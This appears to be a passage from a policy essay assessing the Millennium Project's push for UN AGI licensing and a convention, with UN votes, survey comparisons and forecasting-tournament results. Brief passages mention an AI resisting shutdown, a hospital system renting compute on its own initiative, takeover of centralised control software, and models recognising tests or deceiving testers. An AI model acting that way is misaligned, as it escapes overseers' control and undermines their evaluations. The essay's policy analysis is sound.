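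The two leading AI powers could make the system pointless by staying out. Kelly (2025), in *The Global Risk in Trump’s AI Action Plan and the Need for Governance*, argues that the US government's July 2025 plan increases the risk of AGI emerging before its developers are ready to contain it. In September 2025, the United States told the Security Council that it rejected centralised international control of AI.

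In his Club of Rome article, Glenn replies by pointing to the Cold War. Many people thought nuclear war was inevitable, but shared fear of the arms race led to agreements to manage it, and he argues that shared fear of an AGI race should do the same. The comparison gives some hope, but less than he suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first nuclear test ban in 1963, after Hiroshima, hundreds of test explosions and the Cuban missile crisis. Their leaders knew the bomb worked and didn't expect it to cure diseases or make their companies rich. A frightening accident with AI might change governments' minds, but the panel's plan is meant to put rules in place before one happens.

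A smaller agreement, of the kind Wood would start with, may be more realistic. A few countries control the supply of advanced AI chips, and an agreement among them could do more in its first year than a treaty among 150 countries that make none. The excluded countries would have good reason to complain that they had no say. The panel's best argument for the UN is that all countries would bear the risks and only the UN represents them all. The excluded countries could get a say later, when states turned the smaller agreement into a convention.

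### Treaties that take longer than AGI

In 2023, the Project estimated that international rules would take about ten years. In both of his 2025 slide sets, Glenn wanted a special session, an international agency and national licensing within three years, or by late 2028. He quoted Geoffrey Hinton's remark that this may be impossible but people have to try.

Three years would be very fast. The IAEA took about three and a half years from President Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to its founding in July 1957, and it had the support of both superpowers. The climate convention opened for signature in 1992, but the first protocol with binding limits on emissions took effect only in 2005. An AGI treaty could come as quickly as the agreement to protect the ozone layer, but ozone-depleting chemicals had few producers, who were already developing substitutes.

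National laws could come before the convention. In his 2026 slides, Glenn proposes that the Inter-Parliamentary Union work with AGI experts on model legislation that any parliament could adapt for its own licensing system. This would probably produce results sooner. It would also give the UN agency something to certify, since no country currently has an AGI licence.

Wood helped write the Project's original questions on AGI but has since changed his priorities. In his 2025 review of Glenn's book, he argued that the world should pause development of any AI that could lead to self-improving AGI until people can be highly confident of a good result. He put the chance of such a pause at about two in three. Online commenters called it impossible, and one put the chance at 1 per cent.

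A pause would also need inspectors, and a country that broke it secretly could gain a large lead. But checking that nobody is running an enormous training project, though hard, would be easier than certifying that a finished AGI will behave well for years. If it remains impossible to prove that an AGI is safe, the Project's licences and Wood's pause would have nearly the same effect on an honest developer.

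### Who controls the controllers

The panel feared that AGI could concentrate power in a few hands, but a licensing agency could have the same effect, because large companies can pay for audits, lawyers and secure buildings more easily than small ones. The Project also wants UN software to be considered for every licensed AGI. A government, criminal group or AGI that took over this software might gain control of all the licensed systems at once.

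Survey participants saw part of this danger. One asked who would regulate the regulators. Another wanted auditors from countries that aren't deeply involved in AI, and a third wanted operators to have secure jobs, high pay and protection for themselves and their families, so that criminals couldn't bribe or threaten them. A different participant wanted to leave as much as possible to citizens and states, with the UN agency stepping in only where they couldn't manage.

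These precautions are sensible, but they don't remove the basic conflict between making AGI easier to inspect and preventing concentrated power. Inspectors can watch five AGI developers much more closely than five thousand, yet those five would have enormous power. The panel wanted the convention to guarantee every country a fair share of the benefits, but didn't say how the convention would take that share from a company or government that already had an AGI. Glenn's book lists the growing centralisation of power and the reliability of alignment among its unresolved issues.

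### Deciding when a system counts as AGI

The panel did not settle which definition of AGI a licensing law should use. Its summary defines AGI only by breadth of ability, while its terms of reference also include code editing and autonomous action.

By May 2026, Glenn had divided AGI into three stages. Early AGI matches the panel's summary, and he noted that some people think it already exists. Mid AGI, which he thought developers could achieve in two to five years, rewrites its own code and improves itself. In the last stage, AGI becomes ASI. If a licensing law covers early AGI, regulators may already be late, and many systems now on the market could be illegal the day it takes effect. If it covers only mid AGI, a company could avoid it by keeping people nominally in charge of each code change.

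The Project's proposals have also varied in whether they cover narrow AI as well as AGI. In a 2024 open letter, described in Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*, the signatories wanted a single convention on AI with one section on narrow AI and one on AGI. The panel proposed a convention on AGI alone, and Glenn's 2026 slides again mention a treaty on both. A joint treaty would stop companies from escaping all the rules by calling their product narrow, but they would still argue about which section applied if one imposed much heavier duties.

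Rules based on specific abilities would avoid much of this dispute. Glenn's slides include four conditions under which the head of Microsoft AI would shut a system down: it can rewrite its own code to improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. Inspectors could test for each condition without agreeing on a definition of AGI, and the conditions would fit the panel's idea of tripwires. Regulators shouldn't wait for all four, because a system that met them might also be able to prevent its own shutdown. Tamarack's hospital system had met two when it rented computing power on its own initiative, and that would be a good time to stop a system.

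## The campaign at the United Nations and its results

The Project has lobbied the UN about advanced AI since 2021. It won the support of the Council of Presidents, which can't pass resolutions. But by early December 2026, the General Assembly had not called the special session on AGI that the Project wanted, and no UN body had begun to draft a convention. Over the same period, the UN set up a scientific panel and a yearly meeting of governments on AI, mostly because of other people's work.

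### An office for threats to human survival

The campaign began with existential risks in general. In March 2021 the Project hosted World Future Day, a 24-hour online conversation in which about a thousand people from 65 countries discussed a UN office to coordinate research on such risks. That June the Project published an open letter on the idea to Secretary-General António Guterres in its *200 leaders call for new UN Office to coordinate global research* (2021). The signatories wanted the General Assembly to order a feasibility study for a UN Office on Strategic Threats.

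More than 200 people signed, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Oscar Arias, a former president of Costa Rica and Nobel laureate. The September press release, The Millennium Project's *200 Leaders Call for New UN Office to Coordinate Global Research* (2021), lists loss of control over future AI as one of ten threats, alongside nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, particle accelerator accidents and a weakening of the Earth's magnetic field. The Project did not rank the ten or estimate how likely they were, so the proposed office could not tell from the list where to start.

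Guterres responded by asking Glenn to meet Ayaka Suzuki, who ran strategic planning in his office, according to The Millennium Project's *Updates on the Open Letter to the UN Secretary-General* (2022). The Project then drafted a Real-Time Delphi on the foresight proposals in *Our Common Agenda*, Guterres's plan for UN reform. It told the letter's signatories that the "thrust" of the office they had asked for was now in that plan. The plan included regular reports on global risks and a passage on preparing for existential ones.

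The letter was probably not responsible, because the Project delivered it on 2 September 2021, eight days before Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, which member states had requested and which had taken a year to prepare. His staff could have read the June version, but the Project has not shown that they did. The UN never created the office.

### AGI becomes a separate cause

Glenn spoke about AGI to the OECD's foresight community in 2021 and wrote a paper on it for the European Commission in 2023. The Project also submitted a paper to the UN's consultation on the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that governments were preparing to negotiate. This submission seems to be a reused version of the Commission paper, because in several places Glenn still appeals to the Commission to act.

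At that point he thought AGI would probably take ten more years, which he believed left time to draft a list of safe starting conditions and revise it repeatedly. He thought a treaty and a system to enforce it might take ten or twenty years, or longer, so by his own estimates AGI could arrive before the rules were in place.

Glenn also asked whether countries should first try international governance on a single subject, such as health or climate change. The 2025 expert panel's four recommendations don't include such a trial, although governments might have accepted one more easily than a convention. In the most hopeful of his three sketches of the future, the UN agency has its own AGI because nothing else can keep up with the other AGIs, so the agency would depend on the kind of machine it was supposed to control.

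In March 2024 the science councillor at the Chinese embassy in Washington asked to see Glenn about the Project's AGI study, and they talked for two hours, according to The Millennium Project's *Meeting with the Science Councilor of the Embassy of China* (2024). The Project called the meeting very positive but reported no commitment.

### The 2024 letter and the former presidents

On 9 September 2024 the Project and two partner organisations sent a second open letter, this time to Philémon Yang, the incoming President of the General Assembly. Its 230 signatories wanted a special session on AGI at which the Assembly would create a "committee of the willing" to draft a UN convention on AI. The convention could then lead to a specialised agency.

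The Millennium Project's announcement, *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), says that the Project's study rated a system run by several kinds of institution, with people and AI working together, as the most likely to keep AI in line with human rights. This appears to refer to the TransInstitution, which narrowly led the 2023 survey, but for effectiveness in general.

The President also could not grant the letter's main request, a special session. The President can organise briefings and debates, but only the Security Council or a majority of member states can request a special session. In its 2021 memo, the Project had acknowledged that its earlier proposal needed the support of governments.

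Twelve days after the letter, Glenn spoke to the Council of Presidents in New York. *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2024) recounts that twelve former Assembly presidents attended and responded well to his suggestion of a three-to-five-day session on AGI. He was due to speak the following month at the Council's annual meeting in Seoul, where the former presidents called for the expert panel he later chaired.

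The link between the campaign and this decision is unusually clear. The terms of reference, which dw2 reproduces in part, use the Project's definition of AGI almost word for word. Glenn had also suggested a special session to the former presidents a month before the Seoul meeting, so when his panel called for one in 2025, it was partly repeating his own proposal to them. The panel added the support of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, which a letter from futurists could not have provided.

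### The push after the panel's report

The Project used the panel's report to seek meetings at the UN. It expected the report to come up when the Security Council discussed AI on 24 September 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *Glenn speaking at the Council of Presidents of the UNGA* (2025). Glenn's account of that week, *Mini Trip Report* (2025), does not mention anyone raising it there. Glenn and Mariana Todorova met the Council of Presidents and then had dinner with Annalena Baerbock, the new Assembly President. The conversation covered AGI and whether the UN's new scientific panel should have a working group on it.

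The Millennium Project (2025) also reported that the Council of Presidents adopted a declaration that mentioned AGI, and that the week's talks were "paving the way" for an informal group of countries to lead on the subject. In its accounts of these meetings, the Project names former leaders, researchers and UN staff, but no government that had agreed to request a special session.

In March 2026 the Club of Rome, an international group known for its 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*, published a third letter. More than thirty people from think tanks, universities and civil society signed it, according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). Glenn signed it, as did others who had worked with the Project before, including Barry Hughes, whose Denver model had produced the Project's country indexes.

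Some of the signatories' requests were more practical than before. Besides the special session, they asked the Assembly President to send the expert panel's report to all member states and arrange a briefing on it, which a President can do. They also asked for the UN's scientific panel to create a working group on AGI. *A Necessary Precaution* (Fucsko, 2026), an essay supporting the letter, reprints the text.

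Two of the letter's claims were weak, and checking either would have given a diplomat reason to doubt the rest. The signatories wrote that technology companies expected to invest $650 billion in AGI, but this figure matches early estimates of the largest companies' total capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres for ordinary AI and cloud services. They also wrote that the journal *Nature* had "announced" early forms of AGI, which seems to refer to an opinion article by four academics that the journal published that February.

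Glenn briefed the Council of Presidents again in May, during a visit to Shanghai and Hangzhou that the Council and a Zhejiang University business school sponsored. The Millennium Project's *Jerome Glenn Briefs UN Leaders and Tech Pioneers in China* (2026) describes a treaty, national licensing and a study of a possible UN AGI Agency as options for the Assembly. In the autumn the Project promoted its new scenarios. In *AI/AGI Diplomacy and Great Power Rivalry*, Di Berardo (2026) announced a 4 December forum in Bangkok whose speakers would include Glenn, a Bangladeshi ambassador and a Chinese security researcher.

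Turnover at the UN slows this kind of campaign. The Assembly elects a new President every year, so the Project appealed to Yang in 2024, to Baerbock in 2025 and 2026, and has had to start again with her successor. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. The former presidents on the Council stay, so they are useful long-term allies, but they no longer control the agenda.

### What the UN decided

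Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact at a UN summit in September 2024. In it, they promised a scientific panel on non-military AI and a regular international dialogue on how to govern it. Glenn was pleased that the text included AI governance but noted that it did not mention AGI by name.

The General Assembly created both bodies without a vote in August 2025, through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. It can brief the Assembly up to twice a year, according to the United Nations. Its members serve in a personal capacity. Guterres told them at their first meeting that their work was scientific, unlike the policy work of an earlier UN group. The panel therefore gives governments evidence but can't write rules.

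The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies, researchers and civil society together to compare approaches. The UN scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the next for New York in 2027. The Dialogue can't make binding rules, although a treaty proposal could gather support there.

The United States had argued against the panel, according to Fair Observer, but had not forced a vote in 2025. It forced one in February 2026, when Guterres submitted his 40 nominees for the panel. The Associated Press reported that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and that the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Two years earlier, the United States had sponsored the Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus.

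The latest vote was much closer. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the Dialogue by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while Russian news reports give 42. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

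The European Union objected to Russia's draft, although its members had supported the scientific panel, so the 57 votes against the draft don't mean that 57 countries oppose the panel. Russia's co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The draft also called for wider access to AI for poor countries and warned against letting a few companies or states monopolise it. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), Western governments most strongly resisted the parts on development aid and sharing technology.

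The two votes suggest how hard it would be to get a special session. The Project needs requests from 97 of the 193 member states. The 117 countries that approved the panel's members would be enough, even over American objections, but the 79 that backed the Russian draft would be 18 short. But approving a list of scientists commits a government to very little, while requesting a session on AGI would mean taking a position on a subject that many foreign ministries have hardly studied. The Project's chances would probably be best with a sponsor that neither Washington nor Moscow regards as a rival.

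### The demands beside the decisions

| The Project's demand | Nearest UN decision | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Office on Strategic Threats (2021) | *Our Common Agenda* proposes regular reports on global risks | Some of the work, but no office |
| Special session on AGI (2024, 2025 and 2026) | Global Dialogue, and Assembly meetings with the scientific panel's co-chairs | No session |
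| Convention on AI or AGI (2024 and 2025) | Global Digital Compact, which is not binding | No negotiations |
| Global AGI Observatory (2025) | Scientific panel on AI | A similar body with a much wider subject |
| International certification of AGI (2025) | Global Dialogue, where governments can compare standards | No certification system |
| UN AGI Agency, or a study of one (2024 and 2025) | The UN's advisory body on AI left an agency for later | No study |

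### What the campaign influenced

The UN adopted the parts of this programme that had other powerful supporters. Guterres appointed the advisory body on AI in 2023, and in 2024 it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. He had said in June 2023 that he was open to an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, two months before the Project called for one in a press release. OpenAI's leaders had suggested something similar for superintelligence that May. The Project may have added to the support for these ideas, but they would very likely have reached the UN without the Project.

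Other groups were lobbying at the same time, often with more resources. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and eight former heads of state and ministers, called for binding international "red lines" on dangerous uses of AI, according to CoinGeek, a technology news site. More than 70 organisations joined them. The signatories wanted governments to agree on the red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline that will almost certainly pass without an agreement.

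China has had more success with a different agenda. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted China's resolution on helping developing countries benefit from AI, with the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). China and Zambia also lead a group of friendly countries at the UN, and Fudan University reports that more than 120 representatives attended one of the group's meetings. These governments mostly want training, computing power and a fair share of the technology, so a convention that offered them only inspections would have little appeal.

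Unlike these other actors, the Project has proposed a session only on AGI, a convention written for it, and UN certification of national licences. The UN has not adopted any of these proposals. The campaign's clearest achievement is the Council of Presidents' work on AGI, which began within weeks of Glenn's approach and used his definition. It also gave Bengio and Russell access to senior diplomats, and probably introduced some of those diplomats to AGI as a separate subject. The Project reported in 2025 that it had brought about "substantial increases" in awareness, but it has published no measure of this.

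### Whether the UN panel neglects AGI

The campaigners failed to get a separate body for AGI and have since tried to change the panel the UN created. In the March 2026 letter they complained that the panel's terms of reference "do not reflect the urgency of addressing AGI". Glenn added that its first findings would take a year, and that several generations of AI would appear and be replaced in that time. But the panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months later.

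UN News (2026) lists the report's themes as economic effects; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture and child safety; and management and reliability. AGI is not one of them. Some of the campaigners' concerns could fit under security or reliability, but they would share the report with jobs, disinformation and electricity use.

The best argument for a body that concentrates on AGI is that AGI's most serious risks could be irreversible, while a government can later correct a bad policy on school chatbots. Glenn (2026) compares today's AI to a young child, AGI to a teenager and superintelligence to an adult. He argues that parents who want to influence the adult have to act before they lose control, so governments should concentrate on the move from narrow AI to AGI. The analogy assumes the point in dispute, because children reliably grow up but nobody has shown that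 AGI must become a superintelligence that people can't control.

There is also a good case for the broad mandate. The panel works for 193 governments, most of which have no AGI developer and already have to deal with fraud, job losses and propaganda. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, stresses in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* that AI's benefits go to places that already have skills, data and strong institutions. A panel that set such concerns aside to focus on AGI, which may not exist yet, would soon lose the support that produced 117 votes. Scientists can also study current systems directly, but to study AGI they would have to rely much more on judgement and theory.

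A working group on AGI within the panel would address much of the complaint while keeping the panel's broad mandate. It could report on loss of control and self-improvement while the other members continued with their subjects. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, knows the case for such a group well because he also sat on Glenn's expert panel. The working group is probably the campaign's most achievable demand, because it needs neither a vote of the Assembly nor American consent.

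### The Security Council and Washington

In September 2026, AI company leaders gave the United Nations warnings like those the Project had been sending it for years. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Security Council on 23 September, and the Associated Press reported that the heads of AI companies warned of the dangers of their own technology. A week earlier, Guterres had called runaway AI an "existential" threat and asked for a shared understanding of when more powerful systems need stronger safeguards. RedState's *As AI Panic Hits Fever Pitch* (2026), a conservative commentary that ridicules him, quotes his remarks.

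This helps the prospects for a treaty in that governments can no longer easily dismiss the danger as a concern of futurists. Guterres's idea of agreeing on when stronger safeguards are needed is also close to the expert panel's tripwires. But a briefing doesn't commit governments to anything, and the permanent members drew opposite conclusions. According to CNews, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations. China wanted limits and close cooperation, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that the opposing view would help some major powers keep a monopoly.

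President Trump had already rejected the premise of the campaign. On 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and added, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that sees AI as a race it is winning has little reason to let a UN agency inspect its AI development. As long as this remains American policy, a treaty that binds the United States is unrealistic, and a treaty without the United States would not cover several of the companies most likely to build AGI.

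US policy could change, as it did between 2024 and 2026. But Glenn wanted the rules in place by late 2028, and Trump's term runs until January 2029, so the campaign can meet that target only if Trump changes his mind, perhaps after a serious accident. In the meantime, the most useful work may be drafting treaty language and persuading other governments, so that a proposal is ready if the US government becomes willing to discuss one.

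### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China did agree to talk. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported. Another exchange is due by November. Washington calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement refers only to AI.

The dialogue could make a UN treaty less likely if the two powers decide that they can manage the risks alone. It could also provide the foundation that the Project's plan lacks, as cooperation between Washington and Moscow did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments set up a hotline in 1963 and submitted identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva in 1967. Other governments then negotiated changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the result in 1968, which made the treaty more widely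 acceptable.

For AGI, a similar sequence might start with rules for reporting accidents, move on to shared tests for dangerous abilities, and reach the Assembly only once both powers had something to offer. The present dialogue is still far from that. Reporting an incident is much less demanding than letting a rival inspect a laboratory.

Regulation of military AI is further behind. The UN postponed talks on regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru, and Russia sees no need for additional limits. The Global Digital Compact, resolution 79/325 and Russia's draft all exclude military uses, so none of them would cover an AGI developed by a military programme.

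### Claims that AGI has arrived

The campaign has mainly argued that governments should act before AGI exists. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

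The society, a research association, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, Astra scored 62.7 per cent under the organisers' standard conditions and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The organisers warn that a perfect score does not prove a system is AGI. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had set a different standard, which required a system to complete at least eight of ten varied tasks. Several of the other proposed tests have never been tried on Astra.

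These claims make the subject harder for diplomats to ignore, but they also weaken the case for a treaty on the "transition" to AGI. If Astra counts as AGI, the treaty is already late, and officials may conclude from a few uneventful months that AGI is less dangerous than the Project claimed. If it doesn't count, they may decide to wait for a clearer sign. Huang's company sells the chips and Brockman's sells the model, so both men have commercial reasons to announce a breakthrough.

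Trump has complicated the vocabulary further. *Trump Addresses United Nations* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he told the General Assembly on 22 September that all American documents would now call AI "super intelligence". The Project uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that people no longer control, but an American negotiator could now use the word for a customer-service chatbot. This is another reason to base a treaty on specific abilities.

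## How foresight studies compare with existential-risk research

The Project put its questions about AGI to futurists, officials and anyone else its Nodes could recruit. Researchers closer to the existential-risk community put similar questions to people selected for technical knowledge or forecasting skill. The results are easiest to compare where both groups used a questionnaire.

### Two surveys of rules for AGI

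*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports how far experts agreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do. The team worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. Their survey closed six months before the Project opened its own.

| | Schuett and colleagues | The Millennium Project |
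|---|---|---|
| People invited | 92 | Not published |
| People who answered | 51 | 229 |
| Proposals | 50 practices for companies | 41 rules for AGI and its regulators |
| Scale | Five points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" | Up to 10 |
| Format | One questionnaire, median time 11 minutes | Real-Time Delphi open for six weeks |
| Proposals that over half of raters gave a top score | 28 of 50 (56%) | 21 of 41 (51%) |

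Schuett and colleagues knew whom they had invited, so readers can work out how much the missing answers could change the result. Fifty of the 51 respondents agreed that companies should commission outside audits of powerful models before releasing them. If all 41 people who didn't reply had disagreed, 54 per cent of those invited would still have agreed. The same calculation isn't possible for the Project's survey, because people could join it through a public web page.

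Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they knew when compiling the list of 92, and suggest that later surveys include people from aviation and nuclear safety. Unlike the Project's panel, theirs included staff from the companies building the technology, who made up about half the respondents. Several respondents allowed the team to publish their names and employers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

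Agreement looks much higher in the Oxford survey partly because its figures include people who only "somewhat" agreed, while the Project counted only ratings of 9 or 10. On average, 85 per cent of respondents in the Oxford survey agreed with each practice, and only 4.5 per cent of all ratings expressed disagreement. The Project's most popular rule reached 75 per cent. If "strongly agree" is equivalent to a 9 or 10, the two panels were about equally enthusiastic, as the last row of the table shows. This comparison is rough because people may use the two scales differently.

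The wording also made agreement easy. One statement was that companies should "establish appropriate safety restrictions for powerful models after deployment", and few experts would be likely to object to restrictions described as appropriate. Schuett and colleagues accept that abstract wording probably raised agreement, but defend it as a way to find which ideas deserve detailed work. The Project's rules were often more specific, such as the one requiring UN software inside every AGI, so people had more to object to.

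Some differences within the Oxford panel are more informative than the averages. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff gave the 50 practices a higher mean rating than academics did (1.54 against 1.16), though they gave a lower rating to telling governments before releasing a powerful system (0.5 against 1.5). The groups were too small for the second difference to be statistically significant, but it is the one a regulator would most want to investigate.

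All 50 statements in the survey were about companies, so it provides no direct evidence on a UN agency. Schuett and colleagues expected companies to try out practices, the best of these to become standards, and governments to turn the standards into law. The Project starts with a treaty and works down to companies. Either plan could include audits, but under Schuett and colleagues' plan they could begin before any international agreement.

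### A tournament about extinction

Neither survey had a question about how likely a disaster was. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, focused on this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" estimated the chances of disaster from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. Superforecasters are people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on questions that were settled within two years.

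Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, moved to mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts at every stage. The process was similar to a Delphi survey, except that the Institute offered money for accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations.

It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy about extinction, because nobody would be alive to receive the money if it happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find. The Institute therefore also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts and paid those who did this accurately. This method rewards participants for knowing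 what the group thinks, even if the group is wrong.

The table gives median estimates for the period to 2100. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers' comments on that announcement, and the full results. A catastrophe here means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
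|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Institute reported that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, but the ratios were similar. The experts' estimate of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement may be about how dangerous the world is in general rather than about AI.

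Discussion did little to reduce the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that people may look for evidence that confirms their opinion when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the plan had been to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to produce good shared estimates.

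Several participants gave more ordinary explanations in the comments. Replies to their arguments could take over a week, and by then they had forgotten the details. Other people's notes were often hasty, and one participant wanted small groups to examine their assumptions on calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extreme risks, which would raise their median estimate.

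The format of the question can matter even more than the choice of panel. In a separate survey of the public, the Institute found that people who expressed extinction risks as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. Specialists are probably less easily swayed, but nobody had tested this on the tournament's participants, so a figure such as 3 per cent shouldn't be treated as a measurement in a cost calculation.

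### The forecasts that have come due

The tournament had 172 questions, and by 2025 38 had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants badly underestimated AI progress. On four tests of it, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The clearest miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6 per cent likely and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

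A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Treated as a yes-or-no question, the olympiad gives these scores:

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Someone who had said 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. Unlikely events sometimes happen, so it takes an average over many questions to show who is the better forecaster.

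Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. However, individual participants did not beat a formula that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of the group's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend formula.

This result partly supports the Project's index of world progress, which relies on extended trends. It also fits the Project's work study, in which a forecast of unchanged unemployment would have done much better than the panel. But the formulas did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or rare events that didn't occur. AI progress was neither, so a method that works for infant mortality may fail for AI, which is now the Project's main concern.

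The Institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term fears deserve more trust, but the most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the least accurate. In another survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI tests. If that pattern holds, test results could gradually show whose timelines are better, though not whether AGI would be dangerous.

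Participants in the tournament also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent. Only five people answered as experts in the field, so the expert figure depends heavily on each of them.

### The 2026 panel on AGI

The Institute has since started a panel, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and the public. Surveying the same people repeatedly shows who has changed their mind, which the Project's published Delphi results don't show.

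The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person. The median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they did, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier.

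Multiplying these medians gives a rough overall figure:

chance by 2050 ≈ 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

chance by 2039 ≈ 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20

Members of the former UN General Assembly presidents' expert panel all thought AGI possible this decade, while the Institute's date is 2050. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since the Institute's AGI must excel in every profession, while the panel's summary requires human-level ability in most cognitive areas. "Possible" could also mean a probability of only 5 per cent. A diplomat who compares only the dates may think the two groups disagree by a generation.

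Experts have also become less sceptical. The Institute asked experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

AI systems had nearly reached the level in one of the panel's forecasts before the survey closed. METR, a research organisation, measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. The median expert expected systems to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

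The panel's results have also caused confusion about what its percentages mean. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, it reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The blogger titotal objected that participants had instead predicted how the panel would later judge the matter. Someone certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" could answer 23 while believing that rapid progress wouldn't happen. The Institute revised the wording, and readers acknowledged the change in comments under *Introducing LEAP*.

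### Evidence without a vote

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is a third kind of study, a review of research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Yoshua Bengio chaired the work, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report does not include a panel poll, a calculated chance of extinction or policy recommendations.

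On loss of control, for example, they concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without help. They also reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes tests less reliable. They noted that experts still disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, instead of averaging the experts' views.

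A government can do more with a review of evidence than with a rating of 9 out of 10, because it can trace each claim to a study and check whether the study was sound. But a review is little help in assessing institutions that don't exist, such as a UN agency that licenses AGI, because there are no experiments on them like those on whether a model can deceive its testers.

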